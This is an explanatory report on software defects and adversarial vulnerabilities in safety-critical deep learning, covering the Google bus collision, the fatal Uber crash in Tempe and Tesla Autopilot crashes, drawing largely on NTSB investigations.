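# Software defects and adversarial vulnerabilities in safety-critical deep learning systems

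## What do defect and vulnerability mean in a deep learning system?

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. To make a program that finds pedestrians in camera pictures, a programmer collects many pictures, pays people to mark the pedestrians in them, and runs a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly agree with the marks. The programmer never writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The result is a deep neural network, and the numbers are its weights. Companies and public bodies use such networks to steer cars, read medical scans, watch for weapons and carry out spoken commands. In some of these uses, a wrong answer can injure or kill someone.

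### Where the behaviour comes from

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The results go into the next layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as 0.93 for pedestrian and 0.05 for cyclist.

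Before training the weights are random and the scores are worthless. The training program compares the scores with the correct label, computes an error, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher value would make the error grow or shrink. Then it changes every weight a little:

*new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight*

It repeats this with the next batch of pictures, over and over, until the error stops falling.

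A reviewer can read the ordinary code around the network line by line, but no line states the rule for recognising a pedestrian. Whatever rule the network follows is spread across its weights, often millions of them, and no single weight means much by itself.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's standard for functional safety, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) doubt that anyone could write a complete rule for identifying pedestrians and check the network against it. A rule such as "upright, on two legs" excludes people in wheelchairs and includes some shop dummies. They cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part, and that examples are needed for the rest. Partial rules are still possible. One that they suggest is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Software can use this rule to reject absurd detections, but not to find a pedestrian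 the network has missed. The training images therefore serve as the specification, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states that a "training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification". The set is always incomplete, and dangerous cases may be scarce in it because they are rare in life.

### Six terms and a supermarket scale

A supermarket scale might use a camera to recognise fruit and then print a price. Its makers might have trained it on pictures in which every banana was yellow.

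That gap in the pictures is a **defect**, a flaw in the data, model, code or design that can make a system behave wrongly. A defect can exist for months without consequence. If a customer then puts down green bananas and the scale prints the price of cucumbers, that is a **failure**, an occasion on which the system does not do what it should.

Suppose another customer notices that the scale identifies a mango with a certain sticker on it as an onion. The scale has a **vulnerability**, a weakness that someone can deliberately use to cause a failure. The mango with its sticker is an **adversarial example**, an input that someone has changed, often only slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The vulnerability is in the scale and the adversarial example is what the customer puts on it, though people use the two terms loosely.

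None of this makes the scale **safety-critical**, because a wrong price doesn't endanger anyone. The same network would be safety-critical if it were retrained to sort wild mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The term describes how a system is used, so it can apply to a design in one setting and not in another. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, add that in safety-critical systems the worst case matters more than the average. Getting 99 items in 100 right is decent for a fruit scale but dangerous for a mushroom sorter.

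**Quality assurance** is the work of specifying, testing, reviewing and monitoring a system to find and fix its defects. For the scale, this would mean deciding beforehand which fruit it has to recognise and at which stages of ripeness, then photographing green bananas, testing on them, and reading the complaints after launch. Developers often skip the first step. Kuwajima and colleagues describe the usual practice as taking all the data at hand and splitting it into training and test sets. If the scale's data contain no green bananas, the test set has none either, and a high score doesn't show whether the scale can recognise them.

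Someone can point to the defect in the green banana example, but often nobody can. Salay and colleagues explain that a trained model nearly always has some error rate, so engineers must assume that it will sometimes fail. It is therefore unclear whether a scale that misreads one ordinary yellow banana in a thousand has a defect. They argue that a fault in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network can only raise the error rate, and that it always shows up as a wrong output for some input. A single failure therefore does not reveal which flaw caused it. Training the network again may not help much with the diagnosis, since a second run on the same pictures can produce quite different weights.

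### The chain in a driving system

A car adds another difficulty, because the network is one part of a longer chain. Cameras, radar and laser scanners sense the surroundings, and software, usually a deep network, classifies what they detect as, for example, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a plastic bag. A tracking stage links detections over time, so that two detections of the same pedestrian half a second apart count as one object with a speed and a direction. A prediction stage estimates where that object will be in the next few seconds. A planning stage chooses a path and a speed, and the control software then brakes, steers or accelerates. Kuwajima and colleagues group these stages into perception, planning and control, where perception and planning can use learned models and control can use conventional algorithms.

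Suppose a person steps off the kerb and a self-driving car does not slow down. Several different faults would look the same to a bystander. The sensors may have failed to detect the person. The classifier may have labelled the person a signpost, leading the predictor to forecast no movement. Or every stage before planning may have worked correctly, but a programmer had set the braking threshold too high. Only the misclassification is clearly a deep learning failure, and distinguishing it from the other faults requires a record of each stage's output.

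Some designs replace the separate stages with an "end-to-end" network that goes directly from raw sensor data to steering commands, without separate lane detection or path planning. Salay and colleagues advised that the safety standard not encourage such designs, because the standard presupposes a stable structure of components that assessors can examine one at a time. In an end-to-end network, any such structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily each time the network is retrained.

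The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by what the system does and what it leaves to a human. The table lists them with slightly simplified versions of the short descriptions in the newest edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
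| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Does not need to drive |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Does not need to drive |

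Levels 1 and 2 are driver-assistance systems. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which SAE International (2021) defined in the previous edition as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The "defined conditions" are the system's operational design domain, which includes the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, are the usual example of Level 4, including in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026).

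People misread the levels in a few ways that matter for accidents. A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the car park. It describes the role the designers gave the human, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment. SAE International states that its document is not a safety standard, and a higher level means that the system is given more of the driving, not that it drives better.

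### The case for blaming quality assurance

*Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) offers one explanation for very different kinds of failure. Its introduction briefly mentions accidents involving Google's and Uber's self-driving cars, hidden commands that the voice assistants Alexa and Siri can receive and obey without a person nearby noticing, and an image classifier that has high test accuracy but can be fooled by changing one pixel.

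Ma and colleagues argue that the techniques software engineers developed over decades to specify, test and maintain programs do not carry over directly to deep learning, because nearly all of them assume that a human wrote the decision logic, and in deep learning that logic comes from training. They add that vendors are rushing products out before anyone has worked out new techniques. They go through development stage by stage to show the gaps. A requirement becomes a statistic, such as a target accuracy, instead of a rule. Most research takes the quality of the training data for granted. AI researchers mainly test whether the model scores well on a prepared test set. Engineers then compress the network to fit a phone or some other small device, which can introduce new defects after testing is over. Attackers can also exploit almost every stage, for instance by tampering with the training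 data or crafting adversarial examples for the finished model.

To support this, the team collected 223 papers. They searched computer science conferences from 2000 onwards by keyword and added related work that those papers cited. Three authors then labelled every paper independently and resolved disagreements through discussion. They counted 86 papers on security and privacy, 65 on interpretability and understanding, 53 on testing and verification, and 17 on datasets, which add up to 221, not 223. The small number of dataset papers fits their complaint that researchers neglect data, although the category covers benchmark collections and doesn't directly measure neglect.

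The count measures what researchers were writing about, so it cannot establish why a car hit someone. Ma and colleagues present the causal claim as a belief that many of the security issues are "highly intertwined" with the quality of deep learning software and with the lack of systematic quality assurance across its development.

The belief that these failures come from inadequate quality assurance is plausible but hard to test. Quality assurance covers specifying, testing, reviewing and monitoring, so after almost any failure somebody can name a piece of it that was missing. The claim is informative only if it identifies specific work that people knew how to do but didn't, and that would have caught the problem. It is unclear whether any such work exists for adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues themselves describe a cycle in which researchers publish new attacks almost every month, others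 publish defences, and further attacks break those defences. If nobody knows how to build a classifier without the vulnerability, the cause is a gap in the science, and more diligent engineers would have shipped the same weakness. The later sections test the claim on documented cases, and the answer may differ between car crashes and adversarial examples.

### Which evidence can show a cause

The strength of the evidence varies greatly between cases. Accident investigations provide the best evidence of what caused a particular failure in the world. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates significant road accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it determines the facts, conditions and circumstances of an accident, identifies one or more probable causes, and recommends changes, which it cannot impose.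 It does not assign legal blame, under the same rule, which is reprinted in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. Each investigation explains one accident thoroughly, but because the agency picks out significant accidents, the ones it investigates are not a fair sample of all accidents.

The recall filing comes next. In it, a manufacturer formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that a product has a safety defect and evaluates the risk. According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the company must describe the remedy and, if a crash is possible, state either that it can happen without warning or what warning would come first. Companies are reluctant to make such statements, so a recall is strong evidence that a defect exists. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because the company writes the account itself and can release a software update that stops a car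 from doing something dangerous without having to explain why the network did it.

Company crash reports are more numerous and much rougher. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, named companies must report certain crashes if an ADS or a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. A human may have taken over before impact, so a report shows little more than that the system was in use during that period. Companies must file whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it, and several reports may describe one crash. Makers whose cars transmit good data may report more crashes because they hear of more, and no company has to state how many miles its cars drove. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields that anyone looking for a cause would check first: the version of the software feature,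 whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened.

The data are rough. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) had to exclude 25% of the unique records it examined for a study of Level 4 cars because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash.

A laboratory demonstration can be stronger evidence of cause than anything ranked above it. If researchers change one pixel, leave the rest of the image alone and see the label change, they know the pixel change caused it. But the result holds only for that network under those conditions. It shows that a vulnerability exists, but not how often the same thing happens outside the laboratory or whether anyone has ever used it to do harm. In explaining a real accident, it can at most suggest what to look for.

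Press accounts come last. A reporter can establish that something happened, and sometimes leaves the only public record of it, but early coverage of the causes depends on what the police and the company choose to tell. Ma and colleagues rely on press accounts for all their opening examples: The Verge for the Google crash, The New York Times for the Uber crash and the hidden commands, and the BBC for the single pixel. Judging by its headline, the article cited for the Uber crash is mostly about a different start-up continuing with its own plans afterwards. The examples may still be sound, but both crashes left better records, and those are the place to look for what went wrong.

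## What went wrong in the Google and Uber test-car crashes?

Ma and colleagues' introduction mentions two test-car crashes. In 2016 a Google car scraped a bus at walking pace and hurt nobody. In 2018 an Uber car killed a woman, Elaine Herzberg. The sensors detected both the bus and Herzberg, but the software then predicted the wrong path for each.

### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving Lexus cars was preparing to turn right on El Camino Real, a wide road through Mountain View, California. The fullest account is Google's own, *Scenes from the streets* (2016), from the project that later became Waymo. Some right-hand lanes on that road are wide enough for two streams of traffic. A few weeks earlier, the team had enabled the car to hug the kerb before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that others could pass on the left. This time, sandbags around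 a storm drain blocked its path. The car stopped, let some vehicles pass, and then angled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph, where it hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph.

The car had detected the bus, but its software wrongly predicted that the bus would give way because the car was ahead. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016) summarises the company's filing with California regulators, which lists damage to the car's left front fender, front wheel and one sensor, and no injuries. The crash was apparently the first that a Google car had caused in testing, according to Valvur's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016).

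Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", since there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved. It also called the collision a misunderstanding of the kind human drivers have every day. The team replayed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Motor Authority reported plans for 3,500 new tests. Gizmodo's *What Google's Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus* covered a talk in which Chris Urmson, who led the project, attributed the mistake to "our car making an assumption" about the other vehicle.

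Nearly everything known about this collision comes from Google, which didn't say in its account whether a trained network or a hand-written rule produced the prediction. The crash is therefore better evidence about human backup than about deep learning. The test driver was paying attention but didn't prevent the crash because the driver had made the same assumption as the software.

### Six seconds in Tempe

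The Uber crash is much better documented. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it largely from data the car logged. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) and was testing it on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped beforehand. An Uber employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

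At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling along North Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central median, at a place without a crosswalk. The street lighting was good enough to see her by. The radar first detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away.

The table condenses the car's log. "Other" was the software's label for an object it could not identify.

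| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
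| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds, software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel; impact follows at 39 mph |

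The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The car had begun to slow before the impact because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

### Why the software did not brake

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its label and its tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. The label came with a typical goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. An object labeled "other" had no goal. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the software treated such an object as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

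The log shows that after most changes of label, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so neither triggered braking, although she was walking towards the car's lane.

Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had a few tenths of a second of history and still predicted movement along the lane. A longer history would have shown an object moving sideways across the road, which is hard to reconcile with a car or cyclist keeping to a lane, but it is unclear how the software would have weighed that against the goal associated with the label.

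The design also made no allowance for jaywalkers. Away from a crosswalk, the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them a pedestrian. A correct, steady label therefore mattered most for people crossing mid-block, as Herzberg was, but the software did not label her correctly or consistently.

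Uber had not prepared its software for pedestrians who cross mid-block, although it had prepared its operators for them. Its training course used motorised dummies as jaywalkers on a closed track, and operators told investigators that they met real jaywalkers while testing.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had predicted a collision. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began.

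Uber told investigators that it had added this pause because of false alarms. Braking violently for a hazard that isn't there is itself dangerous, and the NTSB accepted that a momentary pause could be reasonable from a technical point of view. The problem was that after the pause, the car would brake up to the limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. The car therefore braked less when it could no longer avoid a collision than when it still could.

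### How much road the car needed

A simple formula gives a sense of when braking could have worked. If a car brakes at a constant rate, then

*stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph (20.0 m/s). Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s², it needed about 29 m (20.0² ÷ 14) to stop. The NTSB puts it 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact at that moment, more than twice the distance it needed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and needed about 27 m to stop, but it had about 22 m left.

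These figures ignore the limit on how fast braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, braking would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With this gradual build-up included, the car would have needed about 42 m to stop if it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, still comfortably less than the distance available. If it had started 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg before braking reached 7 m/s².

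The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of the decision not to brake for a crash that was already certain. If the car had gone straight to 7 m/s² at 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. With the build-up limit in force, the impact speed would have been nearer 35 mph, so removing the one-second pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster. The crash was unavoidable by then mainly because of limits that Uber had chosen. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, enough to stop from 43.2 mph in about 21 m. The car had 22 m available, though no real brake reaches full force instantly.

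The earlier seconds therefore mattered much more than the last one. Nearly three seconds passed from when the car had 74 m left in which to stop until the software recognised an emergency, and during that time the software kept changing its classification of the object it had detected.

### The brakes Uber had switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize competing commands from the two systems.

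Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active. Herzberg's exact speed and angle were unknown, so Volvo ran 20 variations of her walk. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them, often by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A manufacturer's test of its own product deserves some caution, especially since the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, got a similar result on a closed track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

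In this respect, the experimental system was worse than the production system it replaced. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's automatic braking without replacing all its functions removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### The operator

With Volvo's braking off and Uber's suppressed, the last safeguard was the person in the driver's seat. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

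Streaming records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to Uber, but its data showed no interaction at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. She was looking away from the road either way. The camera didn't show what was at the bottom of the console, so the claim that she was watching the show rests on the streaming records and the direction of her gaze.

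An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. Four days later, in the same darkness, a police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test isn't a fair measure of what a driver would notice at 45 mph. The NTSB allowed for the bend before the crash site and for where drivers normally look, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

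The operator, whom Uber paid to monitor the car, had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. Research in air traffic control and other fields shows that people get worse at catching a system's failures as the failures become rarer. Owners of driver-assistance cars have the same problem.

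### The company

Uber used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to a single operator, because a new tablet had made note-taking easier and the change would let the company run more cars. The operator then had more to do, and no one in the next seat to notice if they used a phone.

Uber prohibited its operators from using phones and had cameras it could have used to enforce the rule. Supervisors said they rarely looked at the footage, but they found violations when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator before the crash.

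Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety management as an extra duty, with no experience in it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber instead encouraged engineers and drivers to follow company norms such as "We have a bias for action and accountability". *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an analysis of the crash that found undue pressure to deliver a working system and a tendency to put normal performance ahead of safety.

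The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against complacency. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation manages risk. The other contributing factors it listed were weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It recommended changes to state and federal oversight.

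Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that with one person in the car, a crash was a matter of "when", not "if".

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, lists the crash as a case of organisations shifting responsibility onto operators. It calls such operators "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The evidence from Tempe partly supports this. The operator had time to act, and she was breaking a rule she knew. But Uber's emergency plan depended on a person staying alert for hours alone in a car at night, which the company should have doubted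 given its own records of phone use.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it used only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second pause and had the car brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Engineers let braking build up four times as fast, at up to 20 m/s³.

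Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, after Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in each situation. Two people sat in the car again, and a camera sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also set up an independent safety department and put an experienced safety manager in charge.

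Uber reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. That is encouraging but not a strong test, because the cars were driving a short loop at 25 mph rather than through Tempe at 45 mph.

### How much of this was the learned model's fault?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the classifier. The agency criticised the software elsewhere in its findings, but it treated wrong labels as expected in a system still in development and concentrated on how Uber had prepared for them. That is a sensible way to investigate an accident, but it leaves open how much a better model would have helped.

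In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) use the Uber crash to explain why even a detailed log can't establish which component was at fault. The log shows that the predicted path was wrong, but not whether the prediction software was faulty or had only received bad labels, or whether the planning software could have coped with a jaywalker in any case. They propose replaying a crash in a simulator, replacing one component's output with the correct answer, and checking whether the crash still happens. Their tool identified the right component every time on a set of real bugs, but those bugs came from open-source driving software, not Uber's.

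Uber ran a partial version of this experiment. It fed the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But the new version also labelled Herzberg correctly, at a distance of about 88 m, so the test can't show whether the improvement came from better labels, from the new handling of tracking history and jaywalkers, or from some other change. The result also came from the company whose software was under investigation, which already knew what had gone wrong.

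A trained model may not have been responsible for the missing pedestrian label. IEEE Spectrum reported that the software could classify people as pedestrians only when they were near a crosswalk, which would be a design restriction that training could not have fixed. The NTSB's factual account similarly attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. But its later analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign them jaywalking as a goal, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects. The later analysis is probably more reliable because it addresses the question directly. People also chose Uber's categories, which forced a choice between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" for a person pushing a bicycle, who has features of both.

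Most likely, the model made an ordinary kind of error and the design around it made that error fatal. A steady, correct label might well have saved Herzberg, so the model's error is part of the explanation. But Volvo's braking would probably also have prevented the crash or made it much milder, as would an operator who was watching the road. The rules that discarded the tracking history and held back the brakes worked exactly as Uber's engineers had intended. The crash comes close to illustrating a general lesson in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that nobody can infer the safety of a system from the reliability of its parts, although in Tempe one part did fail.

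The Uber crash therefore supports the claim that poor quality assurance causes such failures. In 2018, people already knew how to allow for jaywalkers, check camera footage and leave the factory braking system enabled, and none of these required a perfect classifier. The Google collision supports the claim less strongly. Its software lacked a distinction between buses and cars that seems obvious in hindsight, but an attentive professional in the driver's seat missed it too.

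Engineers could also have tested for the flickering labels without understanding the network's weights. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for written requirements on perception, such as a rule that an object must keep a consistent label. If that is too strict, engineers can require the correct label in at least four frames out of five. Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Running such a test on recordings from even a few of those trips would have shown whether the labels flickered for other people crossing the road.

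## Why do driver-assistance systems crash while a person is supposed to be watching?

Private owners who switch on a driver-assistance system take on much the same job as the Uber operator, an employee who was testing an experimental car. The best-known example of such a system is Tesla's Autopilot. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system in privately owned cars, so the driver must supervise it continually.

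A serious crash in a car with driver assistance usually takes two failures. The system does something wrong or fails to act when it should, and the driver doesn't correct it.

### A truck across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, where the limit was 65. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

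According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), nothing in the car's data indicates that it detected the truck. The car didn't brake or sound a warning, and the driver didn't react either. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, nearly two minutes before the crash.

The Tesla's failure to respond to the truck was a limit of its design, not a malfunction. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* describes NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, which opened that June. On a test track, the Tesla's emergency braking handled most rear-end situations, but neither it nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing ahead. The driver was therefore the only protection against a crossing truck. NHTSA concluded that the crash-avoidance systems had no defect.

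Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. Seven times, the car displayed a message to hold the wheel, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. In the owner's manual, Tesla warned drivers to use Autosteer only on roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but this highway had ordinary junctions. The car used map data on the type of road to set Autopilot's top speed, which was 90 mph on this stretch,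 but Tesla had not programmed it to use the same data to keep Autopilot off.

### The wrong lane line

The second crash came on 23 March 2018, five days after the one in Tempe. The owner of a Tesla Model X was commuting to work in it on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. At one interchange, an exit lane splits off to the left. Between it and the main lanes is a gore, a widening wedge of pavement that is not meant for driving and ends at a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

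Autosteer turned the car left into the gore 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later, the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph. It gave no warning, and the driver, who died in hospital, did not brake or steer.

Nobody has established exactly why the car turned. The painted line on the right of the gore had worn away in places, and the one on the left was easier to see. Tesla's engineers surmised that the software had briefly lost track of its lane, picked out the stronger line on the left, or both. Low sun may have affected the camera, though investigators could still see the lines. The NTSB attributed the error to limitations in the image-processing software. This is closer to a perception failure than anything in the Williston crash, but the public evidence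 doesn't show whether training data, network design or ordinary code was responsible.

The emergency braking didn't respond because Tesla had designed it to recognise vehicles, not roadside barriers. NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicles as targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

An attentive driver could have stopped the car, which was 114 m from the barrier when it began to accelerate. The stopping-distance formula used for the Uber car gives about 104 m for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², even allowing for the car speeding up before the driver braked. Steering back into the lane would have been even easier.

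This driver had apparently done so before. He had told family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the same gore, and four days before his death he wrote that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data contain two similar swerves, apparently at the same place, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On the day of the crash, a strategy game was open on his phone, which was using data at a rate consistent with online play.

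The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver failing to respond. It attributed his failure to respond to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on the system. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. California's road agencies also contributed to his death. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier at more than 75 mph, and nobody had replaced it. The Toyota's driver survived, and the Tesla driver most likely would have too if the cushion had been working.

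Two other crashes the agency reviewed followed the Williston pattern. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, and the Tesla accelerated into the truck. In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Tesla drove under a crossing trailer, almost exactly as at Williston, and the Tesla's driver died.

### How a car checks that someone is watching

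These Teslas monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force a hand puts on the steering wheel. Torque is easy to measure, but driving is mostly visual, and a person can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. After the Williston crash, the NTSB called torque a poor substitute for measuring engagement and asked six carmakers to find something better. By 2020, Tesla was the only one that had not officially replied.

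The systems also let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for a long time before warning them. Above 45 mph, the Williston car waited between one and five minutes before its first warning. The Mountain View car waited three minutes in the conditions of that morning. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, required a first warning after 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off after a minute. Tesla later shortened its intervals, to 10 seconds at 90 mph, but even that is longer than the six seconds between the wrong turn at Mountain View and the impact. A hands-off timer can encourage better habits over a long drive, but it can't be relied on to rouse a driver once something has gone wrong.

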